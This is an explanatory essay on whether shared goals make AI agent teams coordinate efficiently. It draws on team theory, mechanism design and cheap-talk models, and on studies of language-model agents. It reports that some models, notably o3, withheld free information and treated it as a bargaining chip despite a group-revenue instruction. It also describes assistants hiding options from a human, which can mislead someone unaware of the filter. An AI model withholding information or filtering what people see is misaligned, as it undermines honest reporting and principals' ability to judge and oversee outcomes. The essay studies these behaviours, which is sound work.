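# Shared goals and commitments among AI agents, and whether they make coordination efficient

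## What does it mean for AI agents to share a goal and be committed to it?

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several decision-makers, each with its own information and possible actions, to produce a good result together. Economists and computer scientists have studied it for decades, and it became a practical problem in AI when developers began assigning groups of AI agents to a single task. Such groups appear to have an advantage over human organisations, which lose a great deal to rivalry, concealment and bargaining. If all the agents in a group have the same goal and know they share it, they should be able to tell each other the truth about what matters most and divide the work with little waste.

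That argument relies on everyday words (goal, know, commitment). Game theory and the economic theory of teams replace them with exact terms, which make it easier to see where the argument could fail.

### Basic terms

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and messages. Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* (2026), similarly says that once the task is clear, agents plan and operate independently, check their progress against real results such as the output of code, and usually stop when they finish or reach a preset limit. Agent i follows a policy πᵢ: Bᵢ → Aᵢ, a rule that maps what the agent has observed and the messages it has received (Bᵢ) to one of its available actions (Aᵢ). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

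Agents share a goal when they all try to raise the same measure of success and have no private goals. If a lists what every agent does, and uᵢ(a) is agent i's payoff (how good the outcome is by that agent's standards), then the goal is shared when uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for all agents i and j and every a. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) calls this a common-payoff game, and *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines a team by the same condition.

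AI agents share a goal only if their payoffs are the same. Two coding agents that are each rewarded for the tests their own code passes do not share a goal, even if both rewards go up when the program works. Two agents that are both instructed to "serve your user" but have different users do not share one either, because their payoffs differ.

Agents have mixed motives when their goals partly overlap and partly conflict. Both agents prefer some outcome c to some outcome d, but for another pair of outcomes, a and b, agent i prefers a while agent j prefers b. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places mixed motives in the broad middle of a range from pure common interest to pure conflict. It cites a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes. The vast majority of these games contain at least some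 common interest.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone: Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative s′ᵢ. Here Uᵢ is agent i's average payoff, sᵢ is its choice (possibly a random one) and s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's choices. In a common-payoff game the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, as the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner pointed out in 1972, but a group can also be in an equilibrium that is much worse than its best plan.

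A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Dafoe and colleagues think endless levels of knowledge are probably too demanding for people, who may manage in practice with two or three. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every agent has the same description of the problem, including the payoffs, and that this is common knowledge.

Coordination efficiency is V/V*, where V is the joint value a group achieves and V* is the most it could achieve with the same agents and resources. This is different from whether the group beats one agent working alone, the solo baseline. A group can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

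### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose two agents face two tasks, one worth 10 and one worth 6. Each agent has time for one task, and a second agent on the same task adds nothing. Each agent's payoff is the group's total, and all of this is common knowledge. The total is 16 if they choose different tasks, 10 if both choose the first task, and 6 if both choose the second.

| | Agent B takes the 10 | Agent B takes the 6 |
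|---|---|---|
| **Agent A takes the 10** | 10 | 16 |
| **Agent A takes the 6** | 16 | 6 |

If the agents take different tasks, they get 16, an efficiency of 100%. If each follows the seemingly sensible rule of doing the most valuable task, they get 10, or 62.5%, the same as one agent would get alone. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise the total to 16 by switching to the other task. But if both switch for this reason, the total drops to 6.

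Now suppose that the agents cannot talk and that nothing tells them apart, as with two copies of one model that have received the same prompt. Any rule that one follows, the other follows too, and the best they can do is to randomise. Let p be the probability with which each agent takes the task worth 10. At least one of them does that task with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and at least one does the other task with probability 1 − p². The average total is therefore

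V(p) = 10[1 − (1 − p)²] + 6[1 − p²] = 6 + 20p − 16p².

The slope of this curve, 20 − 32p, reaches zero at p = 20/32 = 0.625, where V = 6 + 12.5 − 6.25 = 12.25 and efficiency is about 77%. Under this rule the agents split up 47% of the time, both choose the bigger task 39% of the time and both choose the smaller one 14% of the time. A second agent adds an average of 2.25 to what one agent does alone, out of a possible 6.

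Neither agent can improve on this by itself. If B follows the rule, A averages 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 16 = 12.25 by choosing the bigger task and 0.625 × 16 + 0.375 × 6 = 12.25 by choosing the smaller. Emmons and colleagues proved a general result for common-payoff games: if interchangeable agents all follow the same rule, and no small change to that shared rule would raise their average payoff, the rule is an equilibrium. In their example, two self-driving taxis choose between two equally valuable trips, and the best shared rule is to toss a fair coin.

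The agents could still improve on it together. If A leaned a little toward the 10 while B leaned a little toward the 6, the average would rise above 12.25. Emmons and colleagues show that, in a broad class of games, agents can jointly improve on the best common rule whenever that rule involves chance. But the agents here have no way to settle who leans which way. A message, a name or an order of turns would give them one.

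The same two agents fully share the goal in all three cases. Their payoffs and knowledge of the tasks stay the same, but the totals are 16, 10 and 12.25.

### Devotion, promises and binding

Calling an agent "committed" may mean that it is devoted to a goal, that it has promised an action, or that something binds it to an action. One of these can be true of an agent without the others, and they correspond to different parts of the notation.

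Devotion concerns the payoff uᵢ. A devoted agent chooses whatever serves the goal and does not trade the goal for something else. Pynadath and Tambe mean this when they describe team members as working selflessly. A promise is a message about what the agent will do. Game theorists call it cheap talk when sending it changes neither payoffs nor available actions, so that it can change only what the other agents expect. Binding an agent alters its payoffs or the actions available to it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which change an agent's incentives, for instance by penalizing it for breaking its word, from "hard" ones, which remove the other options from Aᵢ.

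In the two-task example, the agents can both be devoted to the goal and still fail to coordinate, because the goal does not determine who should take which task. A promise solves this problem. If A announces that it will take the 10 and B believes it, B does best by taking the 6. A then does best by keeping its promise, so no penalty for breaking it is needed. Dafoe and colleagues, following earlier game theorists, call such an announcement self-committing.

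The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of mixed motives, works quite differently. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so promises to cooperate carry no weight. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other faces a choice between 1 and 0, and cooperates. (Whether binding commitments of this kind can do the work of a shared goal among AI agents is a question for later.)

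Devotion to a shared goal can even be a reason to break a promise. If A discovers halfway through its task that the task has become worthless, it has a reason to stop, but B may be relying on it to continue. Theories of joint commitment address this situation. In a joint commitment, the members of a group undertake to pursue a goal together and to tell each other when there is reason to stop. Pynadath and Tambe deliberately leave joint commitment out of their definition of a team. They treat it as a way agents might do better, and its value can then be measured.

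### The claim in four steps

The case for efficient coordination under a shared goal can be written as a chain:

1. Every agent in the group has the same goal.
2. This is common knowledge among them.
3. So each agent reports its priorities truthfully, including what it knows about the value of each task.
4. So the group's effort goes where it adds most.

Wei Dai (2019) makes a strong, related claim in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Dai argues that companies stop growing partly because coordination costs among people rise faster than headcount, and that a company would avoid almost all of those costs if its workers were all artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a person's) aligned with the chief executive's intentions. The claim covers only the costs caused by differences in values, so it doesn't apply to the 3.75 out of a possible 16 that the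 two silent agents lose on average.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Agents may lack a shared goal because they answer to different principals, or because training has left one of them with an aim that its instructions do not mention. Agents may also not know what the others want, even when their interests hardly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing a topic. One strictly prefers topic C, while the other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. The second researcher may pick D if unaware of the first's preference, which leaves both worse off.

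Even an agent with no motive to lie can report truthfully only if it has a channel to its teammates, judges the message worth the resources it takes to send, and uses terms that they interpret as it does. It also has to be right about its own task, because an honest report of a mistaken estimate still directs effort to the wrong place.

Even then, agents can divide the work badly. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes two ways this happened when Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had a swarm of agents rebuild the database program SQLite. Pairs of planning agents unknowingly built the same idea in different places, as when both agents take the 10. Planners that knew about each other were even harder to manage, because they blocked one another with competing edits.

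Efficient coordination doesn't imply a shared goal, either. If a manager assigns one agent to each task, the two agents produce a total of 16 whether or not they care about the total. When a team of AI agents divides its work well, the cause may therefore be the assignment system rather than a shared goal, and an experiment has to vary the two separately to find out.

### From team theory to agent teams

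The economic theory of teams dates from the 1950s. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) presents the team as a deliberately simple first step toward a scientific account of organisations. Marschak and Radner's 1972 book defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests, a definition quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006). The theory therefore starts from a shared goal and studies problems of information rather than conflict. According to Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, its two tasks are to settle who decides what and who knows what, and then to find the best decision rules for that arrangement. Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972), for example, studies how well messages about prices and demands guide the use of resources when members must decide before they have finished exchanging messages.

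Researchers in distributed AI took up teamwork in the 1990s, focusing instead on what the members of a team must intend and believe about one another. Examples include the theory of joint intentions, by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, and SharedPlans, by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus. Milind Tambe's STEAM (1997), one of the working systems that followed, weighed the benefit of a message against its cost before sending it. Pynadath and Tambe later combined this work with the economists' theory to measure how far such systems fell short of the best possible teamwork. They found that STEAM tended to communicate more than necessary in a significant range of settings.

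Much of that work assumed a common goal. In their December 2020 agenda for cooperative AI, Dafoe and colleagues called for more attention to mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. They separated the "vertical" problem of making an AI agent serve its principal from the "horizontal" problem of cooperation among several principals. Solving the vertical problem gives one person and one agent a shared goal, but it doesn't determine how that agent will interact with other people's agents.

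By 2026 agent teams had appeared in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In its experimental *Agent teams* feature, one session leads, the others take tasks from a shared list, and all of them can message each other. A file lock mechanically prevents the collision in the two-task example by keeping two agents from claiming the same task at the same moment. Anthropic still recommends a single session for sequential work or edits to the same file.

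The largest effort so far is OpenAI's. In September 2026, the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid motion. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whose interviews Understanding AI summarises, explained that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them messaging tools and encouraging them to reach objectives together. He said that earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone and that messages from other agents threw them off.

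## When does a shared goal make it rational to be honest about priorities?

The argument for efficient coordination depends on agents reporting their priorities truthfully, but agents with private goals often have a reason not to. Suppose three agents, each working for a different company, need the same test server tonight. The job is worth 10 to agent A, 6 to agent B and 3 to agent C, and each agent knows only its own job's value. A scheduler gives the server to whichever agent reports the highest value. If the others are truthful, B can report 12 and gain 6 instead of nothing. A and C have the same reason to inflate their reports, so the reports soon stop showing who needs the server most. Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that participants exaggerate in this way whenever an item is given free to whoever claims to value it most.

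*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes the same problem inside a firm. The head office makes decisions using messages from division managers, who each care about their own division's profit. A manager can raise that profit by sending a false message that lowers the firm's profit. The head office could pay managers only for correct messages and decisions, but it would already have to know which ones were correct, and much of that knowledge was supposed to come from the managers.

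### Paying for honesty

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good collective result. Its best-known way of getting honest reports is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule. The scheduler chooses the outcome x* with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. If rⱼ(x) is the value that agent j reports for outcome x, then agent i pays

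pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without agent i, and the second is what they get with it.

In the server example, A wins and pays 6, the value B would otherwise have got from the server, which leaves A with 10 − 6 = 4. B and C pay nothing, because the others would do no better without them. If B reports 12, it wins the server but must pay the 10 that A loses. B's job is worth only 6, so B loses 4.

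The rule works in general because agent i's value minus its payment equals the group's total value minus an amount that i's report cannot change. Agent i therefore does best when the total is as high as possible. *Game Theory* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019) describes this as aligning every player's incentives with the total. In effect, the payments make a self-interested agent act as if it shared the group's goal.

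This only works if the agents care about the payments. Without payments, very few rules make it rational to be honest, as Nisan shows with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If participants may rank the outcomes in any order, and the rule can select any of three or more outcomes, then the only rule that never rewards a false ranking is one that lets a single participant choose the outcome.

Agents can also collude to cheat a VCG rule. If B agrees to report 0, A's payment falls from 6 to 3, and A can share the saving with B. Even without collusion, people may not report truthfully. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes report in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* that in the few existing experiments, payments of this kind generally did not lead to truthful reports, though they mostly did better than the other pay schemes tested.

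### Why a shared goal makes payment unnecessary

Now suppose the three agents work for the same company, and each one's payoff is the value of whichever job gets done. B has no reason to exaggerate, because taking the server from A would lower B's payoff from 10 to 6. The table shows B's payoff when A and C are truthful.

| | B reports 6 (the truth) | B reports 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Private goals, no payment** | 0 | 6 |
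| **Private goals, VCG payments** | 0 | −4 |
| **Shared goal** | 10 | 6 |

B loses exactly 4 by exaggerating, whether the agents use VCG payments or share a goal, because B bears the group's whole loss in both cases.

Let θ be what the sender knows and u(a, θ) the payoff that sender and receiver share when the receiver takes action a. If the sender reports θ truthfully and the receiver believes it, the receiver chooses the action that maximizes u(a, θ). The sender wants the same action, so it can't do better by lying. This assumes that the receiver understands the report and acts well on it.

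Groves shows how a firm can create a shared goal by paying each employee a fixed salary plus a share of the firm's total payoff. In theory any positive share is enough, though he concedes that a larger one would probably motivate people more. The disadvantage is that one employee's bad decision lowers everyone's pay.

### When goals overlap only in part

Many groups fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a sender can convey when its goal differs somewhat from the receiver's. In the simplest version of the model, the sender observes a state ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message that the receiver cannot check. The receiver then chooses an action a. Whatever the message, the receiver loses (a − ω)² and the sender loses (a − ω − b)², so the receiver wants the action to match the state, while the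 sender wants it to be higher by an amount b, the bias. For example, ω could be the share of tonight's testing time that the sender's module needs, and the sender might want a little more than that.

If the sender has any positive bias b, its exact reports are not credible. If the receiver believed them, a sender that observed 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. If the receiver corrected for this by subtracting b, the sender would add more.

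Vaguer reports can survive. Suppose the sender says only which of N intervals contains the state, and the boundaries of the intervals are 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. The boundaries follow in four steps:

1. A receiver that knows only the interval does best by choosing its midpoint, qᵢ = (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2.
2. A sender exactly at the boundary tᵢ must be indifferent between the actions on either side, because senders just below it prefer one message and senders just above it prefer the other. Its ideal action therefore lies halfway between the two: tᵢ + b = (qᵢ + qᵢ₊₁)/2.
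3. Putting the midpoints into this equation gives tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before.
4. The lengths add up to 1, which makes the first interval [1 − 2N(N − 1)b]/N long. This has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, two messages pass the test (0.4 < 1) and three fail it (1.2 > 1). The first interval is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 long, so the sender can say only whether the state is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses. A claim of high need covers 70% of the range, so the receiver learns much less from it than from a claim of low need.

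The number of messages, N, shrinks quickly as the bias, b, grows. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the receiver's average squared error as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3 for N ≥ 2. With no information, the error is 1/12. The table uses the paper's formula to show how much of that error the most informative equilibrium removes.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of the receiver's error removed |
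|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0% |

When the agents' goals are identical (b = 0), full disclosure is an equilibrium. Agents can still learn a lot from each other when their goals differ slightly. But a bias b equal to a quarter of the range of possible states is enough to stop communication entirely, even though both agents still want a higher action in a higher state.

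The bias hurts the sender too. With b = 0.1, the sender's average loss is about 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium, compared with 0.01 if it always disclosed the state. The sender would gain by binding itself to honesty before it observes the state, but a mere promise to be honest is also cheap talk.

Language models do not seem to play this equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the sender's position and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. With no bias, every model reported the exact state. With a positive bias, most reports were close to the state plus the bias, so a receiver that knows the bias can simply subtract it. At b = 0.12, where theory allows only two messages, the paper's measure shows the messages carrying 82% of the information about the state, compared with 18% in equilibrium. Telling models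 to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

The models could be vague. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The experiment gave them no chance to learn from the receiver's responses, however. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite earlier work in which senders trained by reinforcement learning became less informative as the bias grew, so the openness of current models may not last if developers train them on payoffs like these.

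### Where a shared goal is not enough

Honest communication is only one possible equilibrium under a shared goal. In another, the receiver ignores all messages. The sender then has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they carry no information, the receiver is right to ignore them. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that this "babbling" equilibrium exists even when the two sides' interests are identical.

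A common language offers a way out of babbling, because words already have meanings before the game starts. Sobel describes a test, proposed by the economist Joseph Farrell, for when a receiver should take an unexpected statement literally. The senders who would gain from being believed must be exactly those for whom the statement is true. Suppose b = 0 and the receiver has been ignoring messages and always choosing 0.5. The sender now says "the state is above two-thirds". A receiver that believed this would choose 5/6, and the senders who prefer 5/6 to 1/2 are exactly those above two-thirds. The statement passes the test, so the receiver has a reason to start listening. The test is controversial as a general theory, since it rules out every equilibrium in the biased version of the model. Still, it suggests that agents with a shared goal and a shared language should be able to escape babbling.

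An agent may also be told to pursue a group goal without adopting it as its own. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an environment in which ten agents hold information that the others need for their tasks. Each agent earns revenue only from tasks it submits itself. Sending information doesn't change the sender's revenue, and if the information is false, only the recipient is penalised. An agent that cares only about its own revenue is therefore indifferent between telling the truth, keeping quiet and lying. The instruction to maximise the group's revenue would give agents a reason to share accurate information if they adopted that goal, but several models withheld information anyway.

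A related problem arises when agents share the benefits of a project but each bears the burden of its own effort. In *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, Blanes i Vidal and Möller show that members of such a team may conceal evidence against the project the team initially prefers, because they worry that the others will work less hard if they learn of it. The team can then choose that project even when every member privately knows that another is better. Concealment sometimes benefits the team, but the members' incentive to conceal is stronger than is best for them. They do not fully share a goal, since each also wants to limit its own effort. AI agents would be in the same position if each had to protect its own compute budget.

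Even with a fully shared goal, it isn't always worth telling teammates everything. Messages take time to write and read, and Pynadath and Tambe warn that teams that try to establish mutual belief no matter how much effort it takes can perform far below their best. Suppose the scheduler would pick the right job 90% of the time without a message, and a mistake loses the group 4 points. A message that guarantees the right choice saves 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points on average. If sending and reading it takes time worth 0.5 points, the agent shouldn't send it. A shared goal therefore makes it rational to report only what is likely to change a decision by enough to matter.

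### When extra information helps or hurts

If communication is free, a team's best joint policy can't become worse on average when one member learns something new. A single decision-maker can't be worse off on average for learning something, because it can always act as if it had not. Similarly, every joint policy the team could have followed before is still available, because the member can disregard the news. The news may also make better policies possible, and adding options can't lower the value of the best one.

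This guarantee holds only for the best plan. In the earlier example of two silent agents and two tasks worth 10 and 6, suppose the agents do not know which task is which. If each picks at random, their total averages 12. If they then learn the values and both follow the rule of doing the most valuable task, their total falls to 10. The best shared rule would have averaged 12.25, so the information is harmful only because the agents use it badly.

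Players with conflicting goals can be worse off with extra information even when everyone responds as well as possible. Jain and Roy's example is a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. The manager knows local conditions and tends to want more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. A public study that forecasts strong demand therefore makes the manager's advice less credible.

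In the model from the previous pages, both sides can lose by learning demand. Suppose demand affects what the manager wants but not what is best for headquarters. The manager's bias is 0.05 if demand is weak and 0.25 if it is strong, and both are equally likely. Before either side knows demand, the expected bias is 0.15, so the manager can send two distinct messages, and headquarters' average squared error is about 0.043. A study then reveals demand to both sides. If demand is weak, the manager can send three messages and the error falls to 0.016. If it is strong, the manager can convey nothing and the error rises to 0.083. The average error therefore rises to about 0.050, and the manager's expected loss rises by the same amount.

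Headquarters cannot protect itself by ignoring the study, because the study has changed what the manager will say. In a team, no member would use the news against another.

### Hiding information from someone who shares the goal

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an agent will sometimes restrict what its partner can see even when they share a goal. They study a human and an AI assistant with the same payoff. Only the human knows what the human wants, and each may see things the other does not. The assistant interferes with observations when it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff.

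In their main example, a human wants to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. Only some of them work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list and cannot send a message. The human gets a payoff of 1 for installing a compatible version and 0 otherwise. The best joint plan is for the assistant to hide the incompatible versions. If one of four available versions were compatible, a human guessing from the full list would succeed 25% of the time, while a human using the filtered list would always succeed.

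This is consistent with the result about information in teams. Each deletion removes information, but the choice of what to delete conveys some of what the assistant knows. A human who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the short list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint plan in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even when its individual actions do.

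In this example, the assistant has a reason to interfere only if it knows something the human does not and lacks a free channel with enough capacity to convey it. If either condition fails, at least one best plan involves no interfering actions. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to matter in practice, because messages take people time and effort and the two sides may misunderstand each other. In a simulation in which the assistant could hide products from a human shopper, they found that the incentive to interfere grew with the amount the assistant privately knew. However, hiding a product also destroyed information that only the human had.

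An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose it needs to know whether a user prefers computers built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but both machines on offer are built for ordinary processors. The assistant could make one look as if it were built for graphics chips and watch which the user picks. It no longer has this reason to interfere if the human can state the preference directly, or responds optimally to the assistant's policy by signalling the preference through the choice.

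Human error gives the assistant a further reason to withhold information, even when neither side has private information. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the human expects the better setting to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, with the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to its expected value. With the manual, the human picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of about 3.86. With the summary, the human picks the better setting 98% of the time, for an average payoff of about 3.93. An assistant that shares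 the human's goal would therefore withhold the manual.

Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. A human who doesn't know the policy may form false beliefs. For example, someone checking which CUDA versions the machine offers could easily mistake the filtered list for a complete one.

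## Do language-model agents told to pursue one goal share what they know?

Yadav and colleagues measured how well groups of agents do when the sender loses nothing by sharing information. Several widely used language models completed only a small fraction of the tasks they could have completed together.

### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

Ten copies of one model play a 20-round game with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent starts with its own set of pieces and always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as many times as it likes, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Each finished task earns its submitter $10,000, though the prompt asks every agent to maximise total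 revenue.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so each task takes two rounds, and ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × (20/2) = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because pieces spread through the group during the game. This average serves as the ceiling, and a model's coordination efficiency is the number of tasks its agents complete divided by 204.

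The eight models played five games each and scored between 5.8% of the ceiling (GPT-4.1-mini) and 78.9% (Gemini-2.5-Pro). OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50.4%. The scores showed almost no correlation with the models' general ability, as measured by user votes in Chatbot Arena (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. With more time, in games of 30 rounds, o3 did only slightly better, completing 80 of a possible 314 tasks, or about 25%.

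Even moderate withholding greatly hinders agents in this game, because a task needs all of its pieces. Agents running on o3 replied truthfully to about 60% of requests. If an agent lacks all four pieces and each request independently has a 60% chance of success, it gets all four on the first attempt only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time.

### Unwilling or unable?

A low total could mean agents do not share, or that they are bad at asking for what they need and submitting the result. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automatic, the software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents chose whether to send it. When replies were automatic, the software truthfully answered every request, and the agents chose what to ask for and when to submit. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the ceiling.

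| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

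With automatic replies, o3 reached 94.9% of the ceiling, so it knew how to request pieces and submit tasks. With automatic requests, it reached only 15.2%, which suggests that its replies limited its performance. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared readily when asked but often failed to request pieces or submit tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did badly both at replying and at requesting and submitting.

However, the separation is less clean than it looks. o3-mini fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when requests were automated, a change that should not hurt a group. In the normal game, its agents had answered 94.6% of requests truthfully, which an unwilling model would not do. With automatic requests, they also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held every piece, compared with 95% in the normal game. For o3, the figure was 43% with automatic requests and 100% with automatic replies. Withholding cannot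 explain why an agent fails to submit a task that is ready. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed some models. If so, part of the shortfall that Yadav and colleagues attribute to poor cooperation is a failure to handle so many messages.

### Bargaining over something free

The prompt required each agent to write a private note every turn explaining its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

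Although the game has no market, o3 used trading terms 27 times per 1,000 words and GPT-5-mini 14 times, while Gemini-2.5-Pro used them about once. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", and a GPT-5-mini agent proposed swapping one piece for another. Gemini-2.5-Pro agents planned to answer other agents' requests first.

These notes are only suggestive evidence. A search for phrases also catches harmless uses of a word like "leverage", and a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. Bargaining talk also doesn't track the results closely. It appeared in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, although that model's output collapsed when requests were automatic.

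### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three small changes. They added the best policy to the prompt as three explicit steps. They paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece of information it shared. They also hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table converts their results into shares of the ceiling.

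| Model | Normal game | Explicit steps | 10% bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

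The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7%, from 34 tasks to 100. Agents already trying to maximise the group's revenue should not have needed it, since each piece they sent helped to complete a task worth ten times the bonus. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the ceiling. Explicit steps did more for GPT-5-mini, whose output roughly doubled, and DeepSeek-R1, whose output rose by 78%. Hiding revenues helped most of the weaker models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because its agents had used the public information to coordinate.

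### A missing goal or a misread game?

Agents that bargain over free information may never have adopted the group's goal, or they may have adopted it but misunderstood the game. Yadav and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the withholding as deliberate, but their prompt does not rule out the second.

The prompt shows every agent a board with each agent's separate revenue, as if they were competitors. It calls sending information a "transfer" without explaining that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending a piece means losing it. An attentive agent could have noticed that pieces it had already sent were still on its list. The prompt also doesn't mention that the other agents have the same goal. An agent that wanted to raise the total but thought the others were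 self-interested traders might see a reason to bargain with them.

The remedies do not settle the question. A bonus would persuade an agent that cares only about its own revenue to share, but it would also compensate an agent that wrongly believes sharing means giving something up. Explicit steps are more informative because they don't change the payoffs. An agent with no interest in the group's revenue gains nothing by following them, yet they raised o3's output by 83%, which suggests that part of the problem was working out which actions would serve the goal. A more direct test, which none of the three remedies included, would add two sentences to the prompt saying that senders keep their copies and that everyone has the same instruction.

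### When nobody knows which facts are missing

All eight models date from 2025. Evidence on newer models comes from a different task, the hidden profile, which social psychologists have used since 1985 to study how groups pool information. All members receive a shared set of facts that favours a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these reveal the right option only when the group combines them. The task has no directory and no separate revenues, and members usually don't know which of their facts are private.

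People find it hard to share what they know too. According to *Consilience*'s summary, a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups spent much more of their discussion on information everyone had than on information only one member had, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full set of facts.

 Groups of language models reproduce many of these failures, as *Consilience* (2026) also notes.

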